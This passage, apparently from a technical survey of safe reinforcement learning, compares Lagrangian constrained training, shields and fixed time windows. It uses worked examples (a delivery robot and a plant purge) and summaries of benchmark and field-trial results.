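A common approach, the Lagrangian method, turns the limit into a price. It subtracts any cost above the limit from the reward at a rate $\lambda \ge 0$, known as the Lagrange multiplier:

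$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_r^{\pi} - \lambda\,(V_c^{\pi} - d).$$

With an ordinary penalty, the designer has to guess what weight will produce an acceptable cost. The Lagrangian method finds that weight during training. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which the program repeats three steps.

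1. It estimates the reward and the cost of the current policy.
2. It makes actions more likely if they score well on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.
3. It replaces $\lambda$ with $\lambda + \eta\,(V_c^{\pi} - d)$, where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, but never drops under 0.

The program also needs an upper bound on the penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier). If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and some policy can keep its cost at least $\xi$ below the limit, the optimal weight is at most $2/(\xi(1-\gamma))$. With a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is 200 when $\xi = 1$ and 2,000 when $\xi = 0.1$. A cost limit that policies can barely meet may therefore require a very large weight.

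### Why the best policy may randomise

In a constructed example, a delivery robot has two routes. A shortcut earns 10 points per trip but damages 10% of parcels. The road earns 2.5 points and damages none. The designer allows damage on 4% of trips on average.

Always taking the shortcut breaks the limit, and always taking the road earns only 2.5 points. The best policy takes the shortcut at random on 40% of trips. It damages exactly 4% of parcels and earns $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 2.5 = 5.5$ points on average.

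Randomising helps because it uses up the whole allowance. With $W$ limits, an optimal policy can choose once, at random, among $W+1$ deterministic policies and then follow the chosen one. According to *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012), these policies can form a sequence in which each differs from the next in one state. With one limit, the choice is therefore between two policies that differ in only one state.

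Some users, for example in medicine, will not accept random decisions. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) measured how much performance is lost by banning randomisation when the controller cannot see the full state. The loss was negligible in most test problems but substantial in some tasks that involved crossing a grid in a fixed number of steps. The loss is also large for the delivery robot, 3 of the 5.5 points, because there are only two routes.

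A hard action window does not create this problem, because some deterministic policy is still the best once the state includes the clock.

### A price that overshoots

The same robot example shows why Lagrangian training can be unstable. The two routes are equally good when $10 - 0.1\lambda = 2.5$, which gives a penalty $\lambda$ of 75 points per damaged parcel. Suppose that the robot always takes the better route at the current penalty, and that the step size is 500. Each update then raises the penalty by 30 after the shortcut and lowers it by 20 after the road, so the penalty never settles at 75 and the robot keeps switching routes.

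The penalty rises from 0 to 30, 60 and then 90, when the robot switches to the road. It then moves through 70, 100, 80 and 60 back to 90, and the cycle repeats. The robot takes the shortcut in two of every five rounds, so damage averages 4% over the cycle, exactly the limit. But the damage rate in any single round is either 10% or 0, and the policy the engineers end up with depends on when they stop training.

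Zaccaria and colleagues' guarantee has the same limitation. Apart from errors in estimation and modelling, their bound on the average violation shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so reducing it to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds. The bound holds for the average over all policies that training produces, not for each policy or for the last one. Engineers could reproduce that average by keeping all the policies and drawing one at random for each run.

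Real algorithms usually change the policy gradually, which makes the jumps smaller, but oscillation is still a widely recognised problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares the basic update of the penalty weight to integral control, which responds to the accumulated error. The weight therefore stays high for some time after the cost has fallen below the limit. One remedy is PID control, which also responds to the current violation and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of the disturbances that affect the cost, and reports less oscillation in simulations.

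A designer may also want a separate limit for each state, so that safe states cannot offset dangerous ones. This requires a penalty weight (a Lagrange multiplier) for each state, usually computed by a neural network. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that such a network makes the oscillation worse, and adds a quadratic penalty that takes effect as soon as a violation occurs.

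### What an average limit permits

An average cost can hide rare disasters just as an average reward can. A limit of one minute of overheating per day on average permits one minute every day, but it also permits 100 minutes on one day in a hundred, which could destroy the equipment. Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*. Hard safety requirements concern the worst case, and it is difficult to find a limit on total cost that guarantees the system will never enter an unsafe state.

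Rare disasters cause a further problem because training has to measure how often they happen. Suppose that the limit allows one disaster in 100,000 runs and the current policy causes one in 10,000. If each update uses 1,000 runs, about 90% of updates see no disaster. The measured disaster rate is then zero and the penalty for disasters falls, although the true rate is ten times the limit. When a disaster does occur, the measured rate is at least 100 times the limit and the penalty jumps. The penalty rises on average, but only because disasters keep happening, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not in a plant.

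A fixed window doesn't require measuring cost, but constrained training can limit quantities that a rule about the clock can't, such as total wear, energy use or average delay. In the purge example, constrained training could leave hour 2 open for early days.

### Demanding safety at every step

A constraint can apply at each step rather than to an average, which is the strongest reply to the objection about averages. Shields can enforce safety this way, and so can some versions of constrained reinforcement learning.

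One approach keeps track of how much of the allowance remains. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, add the remaining budget to the state, because the best action may depend on how much the run has already used. Their method then works backwards from the last step. For a limit on cost, let $\mathcal{F}_t$ contain every combination of state and remaining budget $b$ from which the system can certainly finish without overspending. The permitted actions at step $t$ are

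$$A_t(s,b) = \{a : (s',\, b - c(s,a)) \in \mathcal{F}_{t+1} \text{ for every possible next state } s'\}.$$

This is the same kind of permitted set as a window's $A(s,t)$, except that it also depends on how much of the budget the run has already used.

Ganguly and Ghosh want the constraint to hold even if the real system differs from the simulator. They allow the transition probabilities to vary within a set range, and the worst ones may occur at every step, depending on what has happened so far. With high probability, the policy they learn exceeds the limit on worst-case expected cost by at most $\epsilon$. Its reward is at most $\epsilon$ below that of any policy that meets the limit along every possible run. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to $H^5/\epsilon^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the samples by 32. The method also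 needs a simulator that can start from any state and try any action.

Stricter constraints can remove the need to randomise. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that if the limit has to hold after every possible history, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. The history includes the action the policy has just drawn, so each action it might draw has to be acceptable on its own. If the delivery robot had to keep expected damage within 4% on each trip after choosing its route, it could never take the shortcut, and its average would fall from 5.5 points to 2.5.

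#### Safety while learning

Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) go further in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, where every step must be safe, even during training. The algorithm first explores only within a policy already known to be safe. It then estimates which other actions are safe, working backwards to avoid actions that look harmless now but could lead to an unsafe state later. The total reward it loses while learning grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

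The result depends on three assumptions:

- The designer knows a safe starting policy and how safe each of its steps is. Without one, nothing could prevent an unsafe action in the first episode.
- The designer knows which next states each action can lead to, though not how likely they are. If the list omits an unsafe state, the algorithm may enter it. If the list includes an unsafe state that never occurs, the algorithm may permanently avoid the best action.
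- The transition probabilities and the safety values are linear functions of known features. This lets the algorithm judge untried actions from the results of others.

A fixed window requires its default action to be safe. The algorithm of Shi and colleagues makes stronger assumptions about safety, but it can discover new safe actions by itself.

### Limits on a running total

*Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints*, from October 2026, compares hard limits with a Lagrangian method on real data. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Here the options are eight categories of short video, and the reward is the probability that a user clicks. No category may appear more than five times in any 20 consecutive recommendations.

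Two methods enforce this limit exactly. One plans five recommendations ahead, and the other picks the most promising category that the limit allows at that moment. The Lagrangian method gives each category a penalty that rises when the category exceeds its allowance. The table shows averages over 100 users, with ten simulations per user.

| Method | Clicks per recommendation, 500 rounds | Stretches over the limit | Clicks per recommendation, 5,000 rounds | Stretches over the limit |
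|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning ahead | 0.462 | 0% | 0.484 | 0% |
| Best permitted category now | 0.464 | 0% | 0.488 | 0% |
| Lagrangian prices | 0.464 | 33% | 0.488 | 84% |
| No limit | 0.464 | 37% | 0.498 | 85% |

After 5,000 rounds, obeying the limit exactly had reduced the click rate by 2–3% compared with ignoring it. The Lagrangian method reduced the click rate by the same 2% as the simpler exact method but broke the limit almost as often as the learner that ignored it. Its penalties may change too slowly. Their updates shrink over time, so a popular category can fill many consecutive stretches before its penalty has risen enough. Better tuning might improve the Lagrangian method.

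Learning error mattered more than the limit. The best schedule within the limit would have received about 0.516 clicks per recommendation, more than the unrestricted learner achieved in 5,000 rounds.

The only benefit of planning ahead here was that it needed far fewer policy updates (57 instead of 5,000). Planning matters more when an early choice restricts later ones. In a synthetic task, each action counted against an allowance for any four consecutive steps, with a weight that depended on its position among the four. The best repeating pattern earned 0.7 points per step. A learner that checked only whether its next action was allowed fell about 0.15 short of the best result, while full planning came close to it. Planning also matters when a window caps the number of actions, since a policy that uses its actions early may have none left for a better moment.

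The researchers also tested routing questions to six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with a limit on the total price of any five consecutive answers. Under the tightest limit, the exact methods never exceeded it and scored about 1% below the learner without a limit after 5,000 questions. Both other methods exceeded it in about 22% of five-answer stretches. Under the loosest limit, they exceeded it in 1.4% of stretches, and the scores were nearly identical.

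These limits cap running totals rather than set permitted times. A video category may appear at any moment if it has appeared fewer than five times in the previous 19 recommendations. By contrast, a window that opens at hour 4 blocks an action at hour 3 even if nothing has happened all day. The two kinds of rule are the same for a minimum dwell time, which allows at most one switch in any period of a given length. The study therefore supports exact limits on how often something happens but does not test whether fixed hours are a good way to limit harm.

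### Deadlines that are part of the task

Some tasks require the system to achieve a result within a time window. Code can make a robot start moving at a deadline but cannot guarantee that it arrives in time, so the designer can only require a high probability of success.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Probabilistic Spatio-Temporal Constraints with Time Windows* (Lin, Koochakzadeh and colleagues, 2023) guarantees such a probability in every training episode. The simulated robot moves on a grid of 36 cells. It must reach a pickup point within 8 steps, then make two deliveries within 6 steps each, and return to base within 12 more. It earns rewards for visiting other cells along the way. About 3% of its moves go wrong.

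The robot has only an upper limit for this error rate. Before training, the method works backwards from the end of the episode. For each position, stage of the task and time, it computes a lower bound on the probability of finishing on schedule if the robot concentrates on the task. It then removes every action that could lead to a state where this bound is below the required level. If no action remains, the robot heads for its next goal. The permitted actions therefore depend on the time as well as on the robot's position and progress.

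In one version, once the robot starts heading for its goals, it has to continue until it completes or fails the whole task. Another version divides the task at its four deadlines, so the robot can collect rewards again after each part. The table shows results for the divided version over 10,000 test episodes.

| Assumed upper limit on errors | Required success | Measured success | Average reward |
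|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 50% | 77.4% | 79.0 |
| 3% | 90% | 97.8% | 49.8 |
| 8% | 90% | 99.6% | 38.8 |
| 13% | 90% | 99.9% | 20.7 |

The success rate was always well above the requirement because the method is designed for the worst case, but this caution reduced the reward. With a required success rate of 90%, raising the assumed error limit from 3% to 13% cut the reward by 58%, although the real robot was no less reliable. With an assumed limit of 8%, the undivided version earned a reward of 19.7, about half as much as the divided version, for nearly the same success rate. Lin and colleagues built on a 2021 method by Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, which guaranteed only a relaxed version of the task with deadlines that could slip.

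Deadlines can also make a problem easier to solve. Zeitler and colleagues study requirements that a policy must meet with certainty. A best policy exists, and can be deterministic, if the requirement is never to leave a set of safe states, but there may be no best policy if the requirement is to reach a goal eventually. Suppose a robot earns a point for each step in the field, earns nothing at its base, and must return some day. Staying one step longer always earns more, but staying forever breaks the rule, so no policy is best. A deadline for the return solves this problem because it gives the robot a last moment to leave. Even without a deadline, Zeitler and colleagues prove that an algorithm can get as close as desired to the highest possible reward in a reasonable time.

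### Tests on operational problems

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tests constrained reinforcement learning on industrial planning problems. An optimisation program with a full model can solve these problems while obeying every constraint, so comparing its reward with that of the learned policies shows how much they lose. The June 2025 results cover eight tasks and five algorithms, with ten test episodes for each combination.

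The table shows the three algorithms that did best overall. TRPO-Lagrangian penalizes violations with a learned weight. CPO restricts each policy update so that the expected cost stays close to the limit. CRPO switches between improving the reward and reducing the cost. Each cell lists the shortfall in reward relative to the optimum, then the measured cost of violations. Cost scales differ between tasks.

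| Task | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding a power grid | 31% / 0 | 17% / 0 | 11% / 0 |
| Managing stock | 36% / 0 | 35% / 0 | 33% / 0 |
| Scheduling maintenance | 4% / 19.9 | 5% / 29.6 | 5% / 25.6 |
| Switching generators | 11% / 9.2 | 20% / 5.6 | 20% / 8.6 |
| Running grid batteries | 67% / 0.02 | 76% / 0.02 | 67% / 0.02 |

All three algorithms met the constraints in the first two tasks but lost 11–36% of the reward. In maintenance scheduling they came close to the optimum but sometimes violated the constraints. In the remaining three tasks, which involve blending liquids and scheduling batches in a chemical plant, none of the five algorithms earned a meaningful reward or met the constraints. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute this to whole-number decisions and constraints with complicated shapes.

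The shortfalls combine learning error with any excess caution. They do not measure the performance lost to the constraints themselves, because the optimum already obeys every constraint.

The results from the other two algorithms show why reward and cost have to be reported together. In the grid expansion task, a second Lagrangian method spent 19 units, compared with 268 for the optimal plan, but its violation cost was 689,140. In the generator task, the fifth algorithm, P3O, was the only one with no violations, but its operating cost was 2.8 times the optimum.

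Switching generators is the task closest to a hard action window, because a power station must stay on or off for a minimum time after each change. The simulator corrects switches that come too early and adds a cost for them. It also adds a cost for changing output too quickly, and the results do not separate the two. A mask based on the time since the last switch would prevent early requests, so constrained training could concentrate on the remaining costs. Ramanujam and colleagues likewise recommend more work on methods that apply hard constraints when the policy selects an action, rather than relying on penalties or later corrections.

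## What do the three methods give on the same problem?

No published experiment seems to compare an hour-based window, a learned shield and constrained training on the same task. *Learning When to Act* comes closest, testing a shield, Lagrangian training and a fixed timing rule on the same simulated machines. Its timing rule sets a constant interval between decisions, which is closer to a dwell time than to an hour-based window. Other studies compare only some of the methods. The purge example allows an exact calculation for all three, although its error rates are invented.

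### A fixed interval, a shield and a penalty

The machines in *Learning When to Act* include a pendulum, a pole on a cart, and a quadrotor (a small aircraft with four rotors) that moves in a vertical plane. The controller must keep each one balanced for 50 seconds with as few decisions as possible. At each decision, the learned policy picks a control input and one of eight waiting times. The longest wait is 0.4 seconds for the pendulum and 0.32 seconds for the others. The shield predicts how far the machine will tilt by the end of the wait. If the predicted tilt is too large, the shield switches to a standard linear controller and the shortest wait.

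| Controller | Pendulum, seconds between decisions | Pole on cart | Quadrotor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, short fixed interval | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.040 | stable |
| Linear, long fixed interval | 0.397 | 0.317 | 0.290 | fails after 1.1–2.4 seconds on average |
| Learned, with shield | 0.397 | 0.317 | 0.290 | stable |

The shielded policy waits as long on average as the failing controller, but it can decide sooner when the pendulum starts to tip. A fixed interval has to be short enough for the worst moment. Long waits also increased the pendulum's overall tilt, which was about 20 times larger with the learned policy than with the short fixed interval.

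The failing controller was not a learned one, so the table makes fixed timing look worse than it is. In a further test, a policy learned its control inputs for a long fixed interval with the shield in place. The shield overrode 80.6% of the policy's decisions on the pendulum. On the cart the results were nearly equal, and on the quadrotor the fixed interval lost only 4.3% of the waiting time.

The Lagrangian version used the same prediction of tilt, but subtracted a penalty from the reward instead of overriding the action. Even at its best point in training, it waited 21–52% less than the shielded policy, and its rate of hard safety violations reached 35% on the quadrotor. The shielded policy had no hard violations, which the paper attributes to the shield's construction. However, the proof covers only a linear approximation of each machine, and it bounds a combined measure of the machine's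 state, which can shrink while the tilt briefly grows.

On a more complex quadrotor that moves in three dimensions, the two methods performed about equally well: the Lagrangian policy waited 0.31 seconds on average and the shielded one 0.30, both without violations. The researchers had also switched the learning algorithm to SAC, which keeps some randomness in the policy's choices. They think this kept the policy away from the limit, so the poor results on the smaller machines may come partly from the earlier algorithm.

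### Rankings that change with training

In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues trained policies to heat and cool simulated buildings. The policies had to keep rooms comfortable while using little energy. One version used a fixed penalty for discomfort and another used a Lagrangian penalty. A third used a projection layer, a kind of shield that replaces each action with the nearest one that a model predicts will keep the room comfortable. Each cell in the table gives the total loss per step, then the part due to discomfort, both in thousandths.

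| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian penalty | Projection layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 / 21.9 | 93.2 / 21.3 | 61.4 / 0.14 |
| 400,000 | 49.9 / 5.7 | 46.6 / 2.2 | 43.7 / 0.10 |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 / 10.1 | 37.8 / 0.6 | 40.0 / 0.12 |
| 3 million | 47.1 / 21.2 | 28.0 / 1.6 | 57.2 / 0.13 |

The projection layer kept rooms comfortable from the start, but the Lagrangian policy had the lowest total loss in the end. After about 1.3 million steps, the policy with the projection layer used more and more energy. The researchers do not know why, but they suspect that the learner credited the action it had proposed instead of the one the building received. The last two rows average only two runs per method, so the final ranking is uncertain.

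Short experiments may favour shields. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on six small tasks for 25,000 to 500,000 steps. Their shielded policies stayed safe throughout and earned clearly more reward than policies trained with two constrained methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. When training stopped, the constrained policies had learned to be safe but not to earn much reward. The shield also had an exact model of the dangers, which the other two methods lacked.

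A shield that learns its model during training loses part of this advantage. The one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) allowed some violations early in training, before its predictions were accurate, and none afterwards. It too was given information that CPO and PPO-Lagrangian were not: a backup controller and a region known to be safe.

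If a good model exists, the designer may not need a learned policy. Chen and colleagues also built an optimiser that uses their building model directly and treats comfort as a hard limit. On the hidden test buildings of a public competition, its loss was about a third of the best learned policy's. Every version of the optimiser followed the same fixed, clock-based rules for nights, weekends and morning warm-up, so the study does not measure what those rules contributed.

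How the code enforces a limit can matter as much as the limit itself. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) compared masks with a method that replaces each forbidden action with a random permitted one. In its walking robot task, a fixed cap on the joints' combined effort ruled out more than 92% of all actions. The best mask averaged 1,942 points, and random replacement averaged 235. On two quadrotor tasks, the two methods performed about equally well. The choice of method should matter less for a time window, which forbids far fewer actions.

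For traffic signals, a comparison between penalties and hard timing rules is still missing. *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) turns rules about green times and skipped phases into Lagrangian penalties. It reports results 10–13% better than three other learning algorithms, but none of them has hard timing rules.

### A home trial with deadlines

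Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) combined a timing rule with a safety layer in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*. They built the electrical systems of four houses, with real batteries and solar panels and simulated car charging, and swapped four controllers between the houses every day for 48 days. Every five seconds, the safety layer corrected requests that would overload the grid connection. The timing rule was separate code that forced a battery to charge at full power if it would otherwise miss its deadline, which was 15:00 for the home battery and departure time for the car.

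| Controller | Electricity cost | Energy above the grid limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fixed rules | €171.7 | 408 Wh |
| Decision trees trained in simulation | €171.7 | 27 Wh |
| Model-based optimisation | €172.8 | 296 Wh |
| Reinforcement learning | €216.1 | 594 Wh |

All four controllers had the same safety layer and deadlines, so the trial cannot show how much the layer or the deadlines helped. But excess energy differed by a factor of 22 across the controllers, so a safety layer does not make every controller equally safe. Reinforcement learning was at a disadvantage because it was still exploring and had only 12 days in each house.

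Some of the excess came from errors in the safety layer's model. Two batteries stopped discharging earlier than the model predicted, and a third would not resume discharging below 10% charge once it had stopped. The layer also counted only active power, the part that does useful work, whereas a circuit breaker responds to the total current. One house's main breaker blew, and the researchers corrected the formula halfway through the trial.

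### All three on the purge example

In the purge example, one day in ten is an early day. A purge at hour 2 earns 30 points on early days and loses 40 on the rest. If an unrestricted policy mistakes $e = 2\%$ of ordinary days for early ones, it averages $12 - 45 \times 0.02 = 11.1$ points and does damage on $0.9 \times 2\% = 1.8\%$ of days. The window with its forced purge earns 10 points every day, so at this error rate it lowers the average from 11.1 to 10.

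We now add a shield that blocks 90% of the wrong purges at hour 2 but also 20% of the right ones. Blocked purges move to hours 4 to 6.

| Kind of day | Share of days | Result | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, judged correctly | 88.2% | 10 | 8.820 |
| Ordinary, mistaken for early, shield blocks | 1.62% | 10 | 0.162 |
| Ordinary, mistaken for early, shield permits | 0.18% | −40 | −0.072 |
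| Early, shield permits | 8% | 30 | 2.400 |
| Early, shield blocks | 2% | 10 | 0.200 |

The contributions add up to 11.51. If the shield catches a share $c$ of the wrong requests and blocks a share $b$ of the right ones, the average is

$$10 + 2(1-b) - 45e(1-c).$$

For constrained training, suppose the designer allows a damaging purge on at most 0.9% of days. The unrestricted policy does damage at twice that limit, on 1.8% of days. The best mixture therefore follows the policy on half the days, chosen at random, and obeys the window on the rest. It averages $0.5 \times 11.1 + 0.5 \times 10 = 10.55$ points.

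Going from the window to the unrestricted policy gains 1.1 points per day and adds damage on 1.8% of days. That is about 61 points gained per damaging purge, after subtracting the 40 points lost to the damage. The limit is worth having only if a damaging purge does more than 61 points of further harm that the score leaves out, such as an injury.

The shield does better than constrained training only because it has better information. It can distinguish most wrong requests from right ones, while the constrained policy has only its own yes-or-no judgement. If the constrained policy received the shield's decision as an input, it would do best to purge at hour 2 only when the shield allows it. It would then also average 11.51, with damage on 0.18% of days, well within the limit.

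The ranking changes if a badly timed purge loses 400 points instead of 40. The shielded policy then averages 10.86, the window 10, the mixture 7.31 and the unrestricted policy 4.62.

### When conditions change

Suppose new raw material makes ordinary days look more like early ones, raising $e$ to 10%, and nobody has retrained the policy or adjusted the mixture. The next table compares both cases, and a badly timed purge again loses 40 points.

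| Method | Average, $e$ = 2% | Days with damage | Average, $e$ = 10% | Days with damage | Worst day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.1 | 1.8% | 7.5 | 9% | −40 |
| Window with forced purge | 10 | 0% | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Shield that catches 90% | 11.51 | 0.18% | 11.15 | 0.9% | −40 |
| Shield that now catches 50% | – | – | 9.35 | 4.5% | −40 |
| Constrained mixture | 10.55 | 0.9% | 8.75 | 4.5% | −40 |

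The window's results stay the same. The shield still gives the best results if it remains accurate, but the change that causes errors in the policy may also cause errors in the shield. At $e = 10\%$, the shield has to catch at least 64% of wrong requests to match the window.

The mixture now does damage five times as often as the designer allowed, because training enforced the limit only for the old conditions. Retraining would solve this, but nothing prevents the extra damage until then. The unrestricted policy is now worse than the window, so the best constrained policy would never purge at hour 2 and would earn 10 every day.

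The number of blocked requests would give some warning. At first the shield blocks a purge on 3.6% of days. After the change, this rises to 10.1% if the shield still works, but only to 6.5% if it now catches half, so the warning is weaker when the shield is failing.

The window does worst when the good hours on ordinary days move to 7–9, because the forced purge then does damage on every ordinary day. If early days stay the same, the window averages $0.9 \times (-40) + 0.1 \times 10 = -35$. An unrestricted policy that has learned of the change still averages 11.1 if $e$ is again 2%. The mixture applies the same window half the time and averages −11.95.

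The shield averages 10.70, slightly less than no shield. It still detects most wrong purges at hour 2, but it moves them to hours 4 to 6, which is out of date because purges at those hours now do just as much damage. Moving them to hours 7 to 9 instead lowers the average to 10.51, because purges at those hours do damage on early days.

### Three layers

Engineers can combine the methods by training the policy with a constraint, placing a shield around it, and using the time window as the outermost limit. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates methods that can guarantee a limit, such as shields, from those that only encourage it, such as Lagrangian training. Limits that must never be broken therefore belong in the shield or the window. Training can handle limits that can be briefly exceeded, such as some power line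 load limits.

*Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the work this way for a spacecraft that inspects another one. A mask removes every move that would need more fuel than remains, and a Lagrangian penalty limits the risk of coming too close. The mask is based on planned fuel use, which can differ from actual use by a few per cent, so a hard limit would need a fuel reserve.

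Whether the outer layers should be active during training is less clear. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard filters when the system runs and softer penalties in training. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) does this for a mobile phone network, where it turns the mask off during training so that the policy learns from violations. That is reasonable in a simulator, but the warehouse robot performed much worse when its constraints were applied only after training, unless it had already learned from penalties to avoid most forbidden actions.

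*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests the opposite order, in which engineers use a shield early in training and gradually remove it as the policy becomes safe. The policy then no longer has a hard limit when it goes into use.

In the purge example, a shield would have no purges to block inside a window of hours 4 to 6, because every purge there earns 10 points. For the shield to be useful, the outer limit must also allow some purges outside that window. The code could always permit purges in hours 4 to 6, force one at hour 6 if necessary, and permit a purge at hour 2 at most 15 times in any 100 shifts. The shield would decide which requests at hour 2 go ahead. At $e = 2\%$ it lets through about eight per 100 shifts, so the cap would rarely interfere. If both the policy and the shield failed completely, 100 shifts would still earn at least $85 \times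 10 - 15 \times 40 = 250$ points, or 2.5 per shift, though the worst single day would still be −40.

Constrained training then reduces how many wrong requests reach the shield. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls training and the shield complementary for this reason. But their benefits do not necessarily multiply. Suppose training halves the wrong requests, from 1.8% to 0.9% of days. If the shield still catches 90% of the remaining wrong requests, damage also halves, to 0.09% of days. If training removes only obvious mistakes that the shield would have caught anyway, damage stays at 0.18%. Engineers therefore have to measure the shield's catch rate again after each round of training.

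### When the layers leave no action

An action must pass every layer, so the permitted set is the overlap of the window's set $A_W(s,t)$ and the shield's set $A_S(s,t)$. This overlap can be empty even when each set contains an action. For example, at hour 6 the deadline permits only a purge. If a vent is blocked, the shield permits only waiting, so no action satisfies both.

The home trial had a milder version of this conflict. In one house, the car could draw 7.4 kilowatts and the home battery 3.2, but the grid connection allowed only 9.2. Near 15:00, forced charging of both could exceed the limit, and the safety layer then had to cut the power. Ruddick and colleagues started forced charging early to allow for such delays, by up to an hour for the home battery. That hour may not be enough if the car charges at full power throughout, which leaves only 1.8 kilowatts for the battery. The 5.12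 kilowatt-hour battery takes 1.6 hours to fill at full power, but more than 2.8 hours at 1.8 kilowatts. Even with the extra hour, an empty battery would finish about a quarter of an hour late, and other household use would delay it further.

The designer has to decide in advance which rule to relax when rules conflict. The two kinds of controller that Chen and colleagues built for the same buildings handle this in opposite ways. When no action can keep a room comfortable, the optimiser minimises discomfort first and energy use second. The projection layer leaves the policy's action unchanged, so it gives no protection when conditions are worst.

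It is safer to avoid such states beforehand. *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2022) does this for a local power network that may lose its connection to the main grid for a set time. The method starts at the end of a possible outage, when the batteries only have to be within their normal limits. It then works backwards one step at a time, keeping only the charge levels from which some permitted action leads to a safe level at the next step. During normal operation, the safety layer corrects any action that would take the charge outside this set. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) likewise excludes actions that lead to dead ends for a simulated aircraft.

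For the plant, the same calculation would include the vent's condition in the state. If the vent clogs gradually, the code could force the purge at hour 4 or 5, while purging is still safe. If the vent can jam suddenly just before hour 6, no earlier check can rule out the conflict, so the code needs a third action that both layers always permit, such as stopping production.
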